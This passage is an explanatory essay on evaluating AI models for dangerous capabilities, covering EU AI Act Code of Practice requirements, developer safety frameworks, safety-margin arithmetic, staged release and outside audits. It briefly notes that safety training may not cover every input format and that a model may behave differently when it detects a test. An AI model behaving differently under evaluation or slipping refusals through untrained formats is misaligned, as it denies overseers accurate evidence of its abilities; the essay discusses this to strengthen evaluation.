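People looking for harmful uses may discover a disproportionate share of capabilities. If they make up 1% of users but try relevant prompts 100 times as often as everyone else, they will make about half the discoveries. They also have no reason to tell the developer what they find.

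### What evaluators and outsiders each have

| Evaluators working with the developer | The public |
|---|---|
| Access before release | Months or years of access afterwards |
| A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests | Far more people and prompts |
| Fine-tuning and measurements inside the model | Knowledge of unusual tasks and fields |
| Information about the training data and earlier tests | Tools and elicitation methods that appear later |

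Evaluators' greatest advantage may be their access to a version of the model without refusals. They can measure an ability directly, while a person with the released model may first have to get around its safeguards. Fine-tuning also helps evaluators, as the experiments with password-locked models showed. But if the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune the model and examine its activations, which leaves evaluators with little advantage beyond earlier access.

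Safety training may not cover every input format a model can read, so a refusal in one format doesn't show that the model lacks the ability or that it will refuse in another format. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which makes its failures weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that testing some abilities directly would mean carrying out dangerous work, such as steps in developing a weapon. Evaluators, unlike criminals, then have to use safer substitute tasks, and a model's score on a substitute may not match its ability on the real task.

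### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including help with weapons and large cyberattacks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

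Signatories to the Code in *AI Act Documents* promise to include open-ended testing aimed at finding "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". In effect, they promise to look for latent capabilities that bear on systemic risks. But the Code sets no minimum amount of such testing, so two companies could do very different amounts and both believe they had complied.

The Code's requirements for elicitation are more specific. Signatories must match the tools and scaffolds they expect customers to use, and the skills of the people likely to misuse the model. They must give their evaluation teams suitable access, including, where appropriate, access to the model's activations and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The teams also need engineers who can find software faults or refusals that artificially lower scores. The Code gives 20 business days as an example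 of enough time for most evaluations. That may be plenty for a known test, but the public has years to try new methods.

The Code also requires companies to give regulators at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a scoring fault affects 10% of the outputs, five samples have only a 41% chance of including one:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

The regulators can request more samples, and they would need to if they wanted to check for rare faults.

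The opening part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows less advanced methods when these can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. The 3/n rule shows that a model's failures alone can't do this in the strict sense. Allowing less advanced methods makes most sense for a model that is clearly too weak to pose the risk, for example because it fails at every component of a dangerous task even after specialists have fine-tuned it. The opening part also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully.

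On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for these models. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It is therefore too early to know how strictly the office will interpret phrases such as "open-ended testing".

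### What developers' own policies require

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most of the frameworks define levels of dangerous capability and describe what the company will do if a model reaches one. OpenAI's, for example, requires safeguards at a "High" level. At a "Critical" level, it requires the company to halt further development until safeguards meet a stricter standard. Google DeepMind's includes early-warning tests with alert thresholds meant to trigger action before a model reaches a dangerous level. The frameworks differ in how often companies test and how much room they leave between a warning and the dangerous level. Few outsiders have checked whether companies follow their frameworks.

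The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published elicitation practices of eight developers with the Code. The measures it describes include flexible token limits in security tests and results over five attempts in weapons-related tests. Even with five attempts, a model with a 5% success rate on a task would fail all of them about 77% of the time.

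Anthropic substantially rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 after finding that capability levels were hard to apply. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version matched capability levels with required safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. A page by AI for Less Suffering quotes Anthropic as saying that evaluation science "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers", and that pre-set levels had proved far more ambiguous than expected.

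Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request an outside review of these reports and approve the reviewers. The version of the policy effective from July still includes rules for such reviews. Outside reviewers can notice when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence, but if they only read the report, they are unlikely to discover an ability that the tests missed.

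### Safety margins

A safety margin means acting before a measured ability reaches the danger threshold. Under the Code, the margin has to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. The Code doesn't say how large it should be. One simple rule would be to act when

S · g ≥ T

Here S is the measured ability, T is the danger threshold and g is the largest improvement that evaluators expect before they next test the model. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of four hours and g is a factor of 6. The developer should then act once the model's measured time horizon reaches 40 minutes. A factor of 6 is plausible, since a larger token budget alone raised one model's time horizon about sixfold in AISI's security tests.

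Developers could estimate g from their own record. For each earlier model, they could calculate the ratio of the best score anyone later obtained to the score at release. If they had results for 20 models, they might choose a g at least as large as the ratio for 19 of them. The Code supports this approach, because it lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the things to consider when setting a margin. But a new kind of tool could produce a larger improvement than any in the past.

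The rule needs a correction when a model never succeeds, because S is then zero and so is the product. Evaluators can replace S with its upper limit, 3/n. With 100 failures and a g of 6, they should plan for a success rate of up to 18%. If the threshold is 10% and g is still 6, they need more than 180 failures and no successes to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

Large safety margins trigger precautions for models that turn out to be harmless. They also can't protect against an ability that nobody has thought to test, because there is no score to apply the margin to.

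### Staged release

A developer can give a model to a small group first and expand access gradually. The Code lists this among possible safety measures, along with delaying publication of the weights. Staged release exposes the model to some of the scale and variety of public use while the developer can still withdraw access. If vetted users send 100,000 independent, relevant prompts, they have a 63% chance of finding an ability that appears in an average of one in 100,000 such prompts.

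Developers can use the 3/n rule to help decide how quickly to expand deployment. After n relevant prompts without a success, the upper limit on the success rate is 3/n. If the next stage has ten times as many prompts, that limit allows for up to 30 successes. A developer who couldn't tolerate 30 successes should expand more slowly or add safeguards first.

Early users may not resemble later ones. The partners and open-source developers who first received Claude Mythos Preview were well suited to finding more security skills but much less likely to discover an unexpected ability in chemistry. A staged release also depends on early users reporting what they find, and a company under commercial pressure may cut the early stages short.

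### Retesting after release

Better elicitation can bring out more capabilities from the same weights, so developers have reason to retest a released model when elicitation methods improve as well as when they change the model.

Signatories to the Code must update their risk assessment when they have reason to think it no longer holds, and the Code lists a material improvement in evaluation methods as one such reason. For their most capable models, they must also provide an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, behaviour and conditions of use are unchanged. That exception is awkward for latent capabilities, because a company might not know the model can do more until it retests.

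Older models are worth retesting too, although the six-month rule covers only a company's most capable ones. A popular older model may have many more users than its successor, and attackers may have had years to study it. Developers could begin with tasks on which newer models have surprised them, rather than repeating every test, and check whether the older model can do the same with current tools.

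### Outside access

Independent evaluators can reduce shared blind spots. In the survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the risk, agreed that outside audits before release would be effective. Almost all thought such audits were technically feasible. The survey collected opinions and did not measure how many dangerous abilities auditors find.

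The Code in *AI Act Documents* normally requires signatories to arrange independent evaluations as part of a full risk assessment. After release, they must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not punish evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

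A company may continue without outside evaluators if it looks for qualified ones and can't find any, though it must take the added uncertainty into account. It also doesn't need them for a model it considers as safe as an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, up to a negligible margin, but such benchmarks could miss a latent capability. The company must also know of no other difference that would foreseeably increase the risk, but that doesn't cover differences nobody has found.

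Outside evaluators add most when they choose their own tasks, because they are then more likely to find previously unknown capabilities, as GPT-3's early users did. Teams that all run the same benchmark mainly check one another's results. However, each team given a version of the model without safeguards creates another opportunity for someone to steal or misuse it, so developers also need to vet the teams and secure their access.

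### Whether evaluations can support safety decisions

The case for relying on evaluations is clearest when a model succeeds. If it completes a realistic attack on a test network, the developer has a reason to restrict it without knowing anything about its other abilities. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that completing a task is little evidence of when a model would attempt it or how reliably it would succeed in actual use. To judge how likely harm is, the developer also has to consider who will use the model and what would stop them from causing harm.

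Critics object that developers also use evaluations to justify releasing models, and a model's failure on a test is much weaker evidence that it is safe to release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that computer scientists can't yet give the kind of quantified assurance that other safety-critical industries often must provide. It also finds no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. A company with a commercial interest in a good result could choose tests that are unlikely to reveal a capability, or use weak elicitation.

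Defenders of these tests can reply that no decision about a new model is certain, and that without the tests the developer would only be guessing. If a well-designed test doesn't find an ability, the estimated chance that the model has it can fall from 20% to a few percent, which may be enough when the possible harm is moderate. This argument holds only if the evaluators can defend their estimate of how likely the test was to find the ability if it was there. Running the same tests on models with deliberately planted capabilities would give them some evidence for that estimate, though not proof.

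No list of tests can cover every ability, so a model with perfect results may still have a dangerous ability that wasn't tested. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that these gaps create uncertainty but don't prove that a model has a hidden capability. If the possibility of one were enough to block a release, developers could never release any model, even one much weaker than those already in use.

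Ordinary tests and a way to correct mistakes are enough for a harmless use, such as formatting shopping lists. If a model might help make weapons, a company needs strong elicitation, independent testers and a safety margin before it can reasonably rely on a negative result. It should require even stronger evidence before publishing the weights, since it can't take them back.
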